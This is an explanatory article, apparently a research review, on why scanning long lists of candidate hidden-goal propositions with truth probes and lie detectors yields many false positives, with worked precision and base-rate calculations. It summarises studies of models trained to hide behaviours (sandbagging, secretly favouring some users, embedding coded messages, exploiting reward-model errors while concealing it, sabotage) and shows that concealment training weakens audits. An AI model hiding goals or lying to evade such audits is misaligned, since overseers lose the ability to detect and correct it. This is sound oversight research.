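# False positives when auditors scan a language model with truth probes and long lists of candidate propositions

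## What does it mean to scan a model with a truth probe?

An alignment audit checks a language model for goals or habits that the model hides from its developers and users. A model with a hidden goal can deny having it when asked, so auditors also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A truth probe is a simple classifier, trained on activations, that distinguishes statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false.

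An auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden goal without knowing which goal. A truth probe cannot identify the goal on its own, because it takes in one statement and returns one score. The auditor therefore has to write down possible goals one statement at a time, often with another model's help, such as "this model favours one country's interests" or "this model does worse than it could on mathematics tests". Each of these is a candidate proposition, a statement the auditor supplies because the model might believe it and deny it. A scan runs the probe, or some other lie detector, over the whole list and flags every candidate whose score crosses a threshold. A goal that nobody wrote down gets no score. The scan will also flag some innocent propositions, which are candidates about which the model is hiding nothing.

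### Lies and errors

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. A model that replies "Toronto" when a user asks for an incorrect answer to "what is the capital of France?" has lied under this definition.

A model that wrongly answers "Toronto" in every context, whoever asks, is making an error. It doesn't believe otherwise, so there is no lie for a lie detector to detect. The same limit could apply to a model's goals. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) think it likely that training could produce a model with a bad goal and too little awareness of that goal to report it. Such a model would honestly deny having the goal, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

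Wang and colleagues call it a lie even when a model that generally knows the right answer momentarily loses track of it, but Cooney and colleagues require the model to know in that context that it is lying. A probe reads activations from one point in one conversation, so Cooney and colleagues' stricter definition suits it better.

Researchers also need a way to test what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may state the fact in plain words, for instance in a tool's output. The model may state the fact once the researcher removes the pressure to deny it. Or the model may have done so well in training that it must have learned the fact. Wang and colleagues used the second kind of evidence when they tested Claude Sonnet 3.7. They kept multiple-choice questions that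 the model answered correctly in a neutral prompt but incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant harm.

Hidden goals are a difficult case because the wording of a model's denial doesn't show whether it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. Both denied the same hidden goal, but one of them was lying. Someone who read the two transcripts without knowing how the models were trained could not have told which one.

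### Building a truth probe

The simplest way to build a truth probe is mass-mean probing, which comes from *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023) and uses only averages and subtraction. Other researchers had already trained classifiers of truthfulness on activations, but their results were disputed.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). The probe reads the activations at one layer for one token. To choose where to read, Marks and Tegmark gave a model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the true version about Toronto. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true". Some of the influential activations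 were those for the statement's last word and full stop, where the model appears to combine information about the whole sentence. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, they read layer 15 at the full stop.

With the position fixed, the builder runs labelled statements through the model and stores one activation vector for each. Call the average vector of the true statements μ⁺ and that of the false statements μ⁻. The truth direction is the difference

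θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

For a new statement with activation x, the builder subtracts m, the average of all the training activations, and projects the result on the truth direction:

score(x) = θ · (x − m).

A score above the threshold means that, as far as the probe can tell, the model represents the statement as true.

The six training statements below have invented activations with two entries each. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), but the arithmetic is the same.

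| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) | 3 |
| Athens is in Greece | true | (5, 3) | 4 |
| Munich is in Germany | true | (6, 2) | 8 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | false | (1, 2) | −7 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (2, 4) | −6 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (3, 3) | −2 |

The true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones (2, 3), so θ = (3, −1). The average of all six is m = (3.5, 2.5). The auditor then feeds in a candidate proposition whose activation is (4, 2). Its score is 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2. If the threshold is 0, the candidate falls on the true side. If the threshold is 5, neither the candidate nor the statements about Paris and Athens fall on the true side. A later section discusses where to put the threshold.

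A more common way to train a probe is logistic regression, which searches for the boundary that best separates the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark argue that it can miss the truth direction when another feature varies in the training data and overlaps with truth, because the regression tilts the boundary to avoid interference from that feature. When the new statements come from the same source as the training statements, they do allow a similar tilt, using the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which would turn the direction in the example from (3, −1) to (7, −5). For statements of a different kind, they use the plain difference. An auditor's statements are of a different kind, since sentences about a model's goals differ greatly from sentences about cities.

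### How far the truth direction reaches

Marks and Tegmark had good evidence that their direction reflected more than features specific to the training sentences. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Truth was also separable from plausibility. Among negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the false ones are often more probable text than the true ones, and probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of such statements.

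They also added the direction to the activations of false statements, which should make the model treat those statements as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean direction from city statements scored 0.77, while the logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.13.

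*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason for a model to have a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false statements near other false ones, a model that detects which kind it is reading will predict the next words better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false.

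Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their experiments cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because their main statements were all simple and uncontroversial. This matters a good deal for audits, since a statement describing a model's hidden goal is true but neither commonly believed nor verifiable.

Later studies have mostly narrowed the claim. They usually report AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every such pair backwards. The choice of layer matters more than the early work suggested. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements but almost exactly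 backwards on the same statements with "not" in them. This inversion disappeared in the middle layers. For statements that require arithmetic or counting, a usable direction appeared only in later layers.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes generalized well across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all of these kinds together did well on each of them. This suggests that a general truth direction exists but that training on narrow data doesn't find it.

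A probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, against a baseline that sees only the input text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested cases where the true answer disobeys the instructions. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements had an AUROC of 0.07, which means it nearly always scored the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful. When the training data also included cases where the instructions demand a wrong answer, a probe of the same simple type passed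 this test perfectly. von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain to be found.

### Scanning statements and scanning answers

To scan a model with a truth probe, an auditor can apply the probe to the candidate proposition itself or to the model's answer to a question about it. A flag means something different in each case.

In a statement scan, the auditor gives the model a statement such as "this model favours one country's interests", and a truth probe scores the model's activations. The auditor also asks the model whether the statement is true. The scan flags the statement if the probe indicates that the model represents it as true but the model denies it.

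*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used this method to look for the opposite mismatch, statements that a model asserts while representing them as false. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and fed it claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Darwin would have accepted. They rescaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. On this scale, the candidate in the worked example would score 0.7. After the training, false claims that the figure would have accepted scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, while statements that are true today and that the figure would also have accepted scored 0.86. The model had learned to speak as the figures with little change in what it represented as true. The researchers caution that their probes may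 track a related property such as coherence or likelihood, and the same doubt applies to an auditor's statement scan.

Format can also make a statement scan less accurate. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a truth probe on answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave in character, for instance as a flat-earther, and on honest answers to the same questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.63 when they trained it on bare sentences, and 0.90 when they placed the same sentences in the assistant's side of a chat and had the probe read the token that ends the turn.

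In an answer scan, the auditor asks the model a question, such as "Do you favour one country's interests?", and a lie detector scores the reply. A flag means that the model's "no" looks like a lie. The detector can be a probe or another method, such as a follow-up question. Wang and colleagues quoted models' statements back to them and asked whether the statements contained falsehoods. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82 across five test settings, which was better than their truth probes.

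Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe works on answers and adds a follow-up question. They build a separate probe for each model under test, as follows.

1. They instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down, and ask it which country a famous city is in.
2. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that a wrong answer is a lie and not an error.
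3. They ask whether the model lied in its last message and allow only "yes" or "no". They discard cases in which an honest model falsely confesses.
4. They record the activations at the "yes" or "no" token, at a single layer, and train a classifier to separate the honest conversations from the lying ones. A reasoning model may think before it answers, but the classifier sees only the answer token.

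The training data must include liars who double down, because otherwise every lie would end in "yes" and every honest answer in "no", and the classifier could succeed by recognising the word. An honest "no" and a lying "no" are identical as text, so the classifier has to rely on a difference in the activations.

To audit a model, Cooney and colleagues ask it about a trait, let it deny the trait, ask whether that denial was a lie, and score the second reply. They also include control questions that the model can honestly answer with a denial, and these serve as the innocent propositions. For example, one of their model organisms holds a trained belief about the user's gender and denies it, and the controls ask whether it knows the user's age or hair colour.

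Hollinsworth and colleagues also use follow-up questions, but they fill in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally, which should help in a scan where some topics raise scores whether or not the proposition is true.

### Measuring a scan

Suppose a list has 100 candidate propositions and the model is hiding 10 of them. A scan might produce the following results (the numbers are invented).

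| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of hidden propositions on the list that the scan flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent propositions that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of the list that the model is hiding, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

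An auditor looking at a flagged proposition needs to know the scan's precision, which is the share of flagged propositions that the model is really hiding. Here the precision is 8 of 17, or 47%, so most of the flags are wrong even though the scan sorted 89 of the 100 candidates correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide because a scan that flagged nothing would score slightly higher, with 90 correct.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the true positive rate with the true negative rate, the share of innocent propositions that the scan does not flag. The scan in the table gets (80% + 90%) / 2, or 0.85, and the scan that flags nothing gets 0.5. On lies that models were instructed to tell, the "did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 across the models tested, and probes built around "were you being honest?" and "was the answer truthful?" had 0.79. Scores were lower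 on models trained to lie.

Unlike both of these averages, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. For a scan, it is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden proposition scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. The table's 10 hidden and 90 innocent propositions form 900 pairs; if the hidden proposition scores higher in 828 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. A detector with a high AUROC can still work badly for an auditor if its threshold is too high or too low, so reports are more useful when they also give error rates at the chosen threshold. For the two model organisms with identical denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.5% and, at their chosen threshold, a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 3%.

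Most such reports reasonably omit precision, because it depends on the auditor's list as well as on the detector. At the table's two rates, if the model is hiding only one of the 100 candidates, the scan will flag an average of 9.9 innocent propositions and 0.8 hidden ones, and its precision will drop from 47% to about 7%.

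## Will the list contain what the model is hiding?

Since a scan scores only the propositions on its list, its success depends partly on coverage, the probability that the list contains the hidden fact in a form the detector can recognise. For a single hidden fact,

P(the scan finds it) = coverage × true positive rate.

If the list has a 50% chance of containing the fact and the detector has a true positive rate of 80%, the scan finds the fact 40% of the time. A perfect detector would raise this only to 50%.

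Tests of lie detectors usually don't measure whether the questions cover the secret, because the researchers who plant the secret also write the questions. Cooney and colleagues knew to ask one of their model organisms about the user's gender, but an auditor of a real model would have had to think of that question.

### Why lists get long

A candidate has to describe what the model does, on which subject and in what circumstances to be specific enough to act on. Suppose an auditor considers 50 subjects (such as AI regulation or the interests of a particular country), 20 triggers (such as the user's employer or the absence of human review) and 5 kinds of behaviour (such as withholding information or giving one-sided advice). Each combination is a separate proposition, so the list has 50 × 20 × 5 = 5,000 entries. If the auditor also considered ten languages in which the behaviour might appear,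 the list would have 50,000.

These sizes are invented, but researchers do build model organisms with this structure. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. They trained others to embed coded messages about AI welfare in their output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. A list matches the second behaviour exactly only if a single entry contains both the unusual action and its unusual trigger.

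A vague proposition avoids the multiplication. "This model has a hidden bias" covers much of the list in one line, but the auditor learns very little from a flag on it, because it could be true of almost any model. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an audit of a model with a planted preference succeeded only if the final report named the preference, such as one for owls or Fanta, so a report that the model seemed biased was a failure. A vague proposition may also be harder for the detector, because a model can flatter Anthropic's researchers without representing "this model has a hidden bias" as true.

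An auditor could instead start with 50 propositions that name only a subject, then test 20 that add a trigger to the flagged subject, then 5 that add a behaviour. That takes 75 propositions instead of 5,000 if the first two stages produce no false flags to follow up. But the scan must now succeed at all three stages, which would happen only 51% of the time with a true positive rate of 80% at each stage and independent errors.

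A test that works without the trigger can also shorten the list. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a small share of a model's adjustable parameters, usually 3–25%, on blatant examples of a candidate behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns it more readily than a model that doesn't. The examples leave the trigger out, so the list doesn't need to cover the 20 triggers, and 250 candidates remain.

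The candidate doesn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly either. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation, Kane and colleagues used examples that dismiss internal safety checks and urge rapid deployment, and the method still distinguished the model from its base model. It did so for all seven AuditBench models they report on, which they had chosen because the hidden behaviour was clear enough to measure. The method takes far more compute per candidate than a probe, since each candidate needs its own training runs, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

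Longer lists also bring diminishing returns, because people and models tend to write down the most plausible candidates first. Suppose the first 10 candidates have a 30% chance of including the hidden fact, and each tenfold increase in length adds 15 percentage points (these numbers are also invented). A list of 100 then has 45% coverage, and a list of 1,000 has 60%. Each of the first 10 candidates has on average a 3% chance of being the right one, while each of the last 900 has about a 1 in 6,000 chance. Almost all of those 900 are things the model isn't hiding, and the probe could falsely flag any of them.

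A language model that writes the list may also stop too soon. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well models find security flaws in code. In files with nine known flaws, the models typically reported three or four. In C files, Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the flaws when each file had one and 15% when each had nine. Finding flaws in code is a different task from imagining hidden goals, but an auditor would still be wise to ask for candidates in many separate requests, each about a narrow subject, rather than in one long list.

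### How often an AI auditor guesses right

AuditBench offers the broadest measurement of how well an AI auditor guesses what a model is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of unrevealing answers alone or a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. The 14 behaviours and four training combinations make 56 models.

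An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model without being told which behaviour was planted in it. After generating 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its findings to 10 predictions, and a classifier checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Runs with a correct prediction |
|---|---|
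| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations based on 106 default seed instructions | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, and in text completion it continues raw text with no chat format. "Scaffolded" means another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with ordinary chat (34.5–35.0%). Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the number and variety of prompts.

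A run succeeds if at least one of the agent's ten predictions is correct, and the agent is not penalized for the wrong ones. The benchmark therefore measures the list's coverage, not its precision. If the agent made exactly one correct prediction in 58% of runs and every other prediction was wrong, its precision would be 5.8%. The real precision is unknown, partly because the original Llama model has quirks that an agent may correctly report.

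Wrong guesses count against the auditor when some of the models are benign. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate how often such an audit flags a benign model.

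AuditBench's rates don't carry over directly to a scan. The agent talks to the model before making its predictions, whereas an auditor may write a scan's list in advance. But the scan's list can be hundreds of times longer and can include behaviours that nobody has observed, which would help with the ones the agent tends to miss. The agent finds flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, because they appear in ordinary replies. It rarely finds the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers that way, because most conversations never trigger it, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent cannot identify what it never observes.

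The averages also combine easy and hard cases. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that learned from demonstrations and had KTO training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these a future model with a hidden goal would resemble, so an auditor can't safely use either figure to estimate coverage.

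An auditor's starting material can narrow their guesses. The 106 seed instructions mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. In half of the runs where the agent read the resulting summaries, it tested hypotheses taken from them. One was self-preservation, which is not among the 14 behaviours and which the agent almost never raised when it had only ordinary chat. An auditor who asks a language model for "things a misaligned AI might hide" could easily get a list with the same bias.

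An auditor can have good evidence and still choose the wrong proposition. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. The summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A list that included sycophancy but not rising enthusiasm would also have missed the actual behaviour.

### How people and agents found a hidden objective

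The best-known test with human auditors is the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, might make. One error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even in omelettes. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. It also exploited errors it had only read about, which is good evidence that it was pursuing high reward-model scores in general.

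Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Those three broke through when they found the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. One researcher on the best team found the documents within 90 minutes by giving the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through its active features, which are interpretable components that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. Searching the training data with the same sentence worked equally well.

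Someone writing a list in advance might have included "this model tries to exploit errors in its reward model", but would be unlikely to have thought of chocolate in omelettes. When preparing a scan, it therefore helps to search the training data for candidates as well as think them up. This will help less when no small set of documents explains the problem, and Anthropic's researchers caution that auditors can't count on finding such a set in practice.

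In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had an AI agent play the same game. It found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat inflated because the researchers also used this game while developing the agent.

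Pooling helped less than it would have if the agents' successes were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer. Under those conditions, four agents would reach 43% and ten would reach 75%. Either the agents tended to miss the same things or the pooling step discarded correct answers, and the published rates don't show which. An auditor who collects candidates from many sessions with the same language model should expect similar losses.

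Prior beliefs can also misdirect a search of the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran a newer agent on a version of the same model. The agent did better when it could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the documents about reward models, than when it could search all of it. When it could search everything, it mostly searched the later stages, because it seemed to assume that misalignment comes from later training.

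### Estimating what a list misses

An auditor can estimate how incomplete a list is without knowing what is missing. One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population from the number of marked animals that turn up in a second catch. For a scan, two people or two models write lists independently. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ distinct candidates and m of them appear on both, the number of candidates that such writers could produce is roughly

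N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two lists of 200 share 80 candidates, N is 500, and the combined list of 320 contains 64% of the total. If they shared only 20, N would be 2,000, and the combined list of 380 would contain 19%. Someone has to match the candidates by meaning, since two writers will rarely choose the same words.

The formula assumes the lists are independent, which is hard to arrange. Two lists from the same language model will overlap more than independent lists would, and some ideas occur to almost everyone. Both effects make N too low and the list look more complete than it is. The 64% is also a share of the ideas that such writers would have, not the probability that the hidden fact is among them. N does not include an objective that neither writer could have imagined. Low overlap is therefore good evidence that a list is incomplete, but high overlap is only weak evidence that it is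 complete.

Combining different kinds of sources should help more than extending one list. In AuditBench, the agent identified the models that defer to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and 41 of 64 with the seeded summaries. For the models that secretly prioritise animal welfare, it succeeded in 60 runs with chat and 37 with the summaries. If the two set-ups failed independently, running each once would find the deference 74% of the time and the concern for animals 97% of the time.

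A more direct method is to have colleagues train several copies of a model to have different hidden behaviours, then have the auditor write a list without knowing what they are. The share of these planted behaviours that appears on the list estimates its coverage. Bricken and colleagues tested another of their agents, which holds hundreds of exploratory conversations with a model, on planted behaviours. It found 7 of 10, but with so few behaviours the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person then had to review.

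Tests that use planted behaviours probably overestimate how often lists include what a model is hiding. The people who invent these behaviours draw on much the same ideas as the people who write the lists, but a goal that arose by accident in training might not resemble anything either group would suggest.

### Methods that need no list

Some newer tools produce hypotheses from the model itself. An auditor can use them instead of a list or add their output to one.

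An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a model that follows an encoded instruction and refuses to reveal it, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%.

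In both tests, the researchers knew what kind of secret to ask about. The models came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues also told their AI auditor the type of secret "to make a single-turn guess feasible". One secret was the user's gender, which a list of two candidates covers fully. An auditor who doesn't know the type of secret has to ask a much broader question.

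Oracles also invent details, or give answers too vague to check. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced invention by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only when at least eight agreed. On a secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. These figures imply that the filter discarded about three-fifths of the oracle's correct answers. Auditors who filter hypotheses this way will have fewer false ones to check but will miss some true ones.

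A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The first copy gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. They argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can take a plausible answer from the question itself.

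Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with such an autoencoder found the hidden motivation of the model from the auditing game 12–15% of the time without seeing any training data. Agents with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found mentions of known reward-model biases.

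The result depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained to describe. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model included the idea of reward-model bias, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through often included individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The descriptions also contain false details, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the input text were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The amount of computation is another limit, because the autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

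Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then train a single add-on that makes each copy report its own. An auditor can attach the add-on to another model fine-tuned from the same base and ask what it has learned. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool at the time. Sheshadri and colleagues now report a rate nearly as high, 58.0%, for scaffolded text completion. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, also trained an add-on of this type on weighted averages of the fine-tuned copies, which raised its rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

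With the add-on, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behaviour correctly at least once. A replica of the model from the auditing game reported only 16 of its 52 behaviours, and never its underlying aim of pleasing reward models. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on two models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. These models reported behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of their responses, but comparable models without the behaviour also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

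A hypothesis from any of these tools therefore still needs testing, though it starts with more evidence than the thousandth entry on a brainstormed list. If the auditor tests it with a truth probe, the two results may not be independent, because an oracle or autoencoder reads the same model's activations as the probe, and a misleading feature in those activations could affect both.

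## How many innocent propositions will a long list flag?

A longer list is more likely to contain what the model is hiding, but it also gives the detector more innocent propositions to flag by mistake. If the list has m innocent propositions and the false positive rate is a, then on average

expected false flags = m × a.

At a false positive rate of 1%, a list with 100 innocent propositions will produce 1 false flag on average, and a list with 5,000 will produce 50. This holds even if the detector's mistakes tend to cluster, because each innocent proposition still adds 0.01 to the average.

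The number of false flags varies between scans. If the errors are independent, the count for 5,000 innocent propositions has a standard deviation of about 7, so roughly 95% of scans would have between 36 and 64.

### The chance of at least one false flag

An innocent proposition avoids a flag with probability 1 − a. If the errors are independent, all m of them avoid one with probability (1 − a) multiplied by itself m times, which gives

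P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (1 − a)^m.

| Innocent propositions | Expected false flags at 1% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 50 | almost 100% |

The chance of getting no false flags from 5,000 innocent propositions is less than one in a billion billion. An auditor who scans a list this long should expect flags even if every proposition on it is innocent.

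This probability is smaller when errors tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, considers a researcher who compares four equally good models in pairs, using six tests that each have a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. The formula gives a 26% chance of at least one false finding, but in simulation it was 19%, because the six tests share the same four models. The expected number of false findings is still 6 × 5%, or 0.3, because fewer sets of six tests had any false findings, but those that did had more on average. Candidate propositions about similar subjects may well share errors too, for reasons a later section discusses.

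Even a short list can produce many false flags if the false positive rate is high. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had language models judge whether a response contained covert influence of ten kinds, such as undisclosed advertising or emotional manipulation. When GPT-4.1 looked for one kind at a time, it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent responses on average. An auditor who didn't know which kind to look for would have to ask all ten questions, and would wrongly flag 65% of innocent responses at least once if the errors were independent. When all ten definitions were in a single prompt, the judge flagged 29% of innocent responses.

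### A scan of 5,000 candidates

Suppose an auditor scans 5,000 candidates and the model is hiding 5 of them. The detector has a true positive rate of 73.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues give these figures for an earlier truth probe on role-played lies, after they corrected its threshold. Over many such scans, the average results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
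|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 3.7 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Innocent | 50 | 4,945 | 4,995 |
| Total | 54 | 4,946 | 5,000 |

The precision is 3.7 out of 53.6 (the unrounded total), or 6.8%. About 14 of every 15 flags are false.

The same calculation works for any list. If π is the base rate, then

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The top of the fraction is the share of the list that the scan flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all. In the example, π is 0.001, so the precision is 0.000732 / (0.000732 + 0.00999).

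An auditor can learn very little from the total number of flags. A model that was hiding nothing would produce 50 flags on average, and this one produces 54. The standard deviation is about 7, so an auditor who counted 54 flags could not tell whether the model was hiding anything.

No published study appears to have scanned thousands of propositions with a truth probe and reported the precision, so figures for lists of this length have to be calculated. The closest experiments are much smaller. Cooney and colleagues used lists of 100 to 190 questions and reported balanced accuracy, AUROC and true positive rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned eight model organisms about hidden goals the models had and goals they lacked, and mainly reported AUROC.

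These tests also have far higher base rates than a brainstormed list would. For the model organisms that hide a belief about the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 controls. A detector with the example's error rates would have 99% precision on that list, compared with 6.8% on the list of 5,000. All 78 gender questions are about one secret, which a brainstormed list might include only once.

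### What raises or lowers the precision

Each row of the next table changes one quantity in the example and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 50 | 6.8% |
| 1 hidden proposition instead of 5 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.4% |
| 50 hidden propositions | 36.6 | 49.5 | 43% |
| True positive rate of 100% | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 3.7 | 5 | 42% |
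| 50,000 candidates | 3.7 | 500 | 0.7% |

Raising the true positive rate to 100% barely helps, because the detector was missing only 1.3 hidden propositions and the 50 false flags remain. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value helps much more. If the model is hiding only one of the 5,000 candidates, at least half of the flags will be correct only if the scan produces no more than 0.73 false flags on average. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.015%, or one innocent proposition in 6,800.

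Tools for catching fabricated citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for such tools. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but flagged so many good ones that their precision at that base rate would be below 3%. The ranking of tools by precision is the same at any base rate, so an auditor can use a balanced test set to choose between detectors if the error rates carry over, but not to predict what share of flags will be correct.

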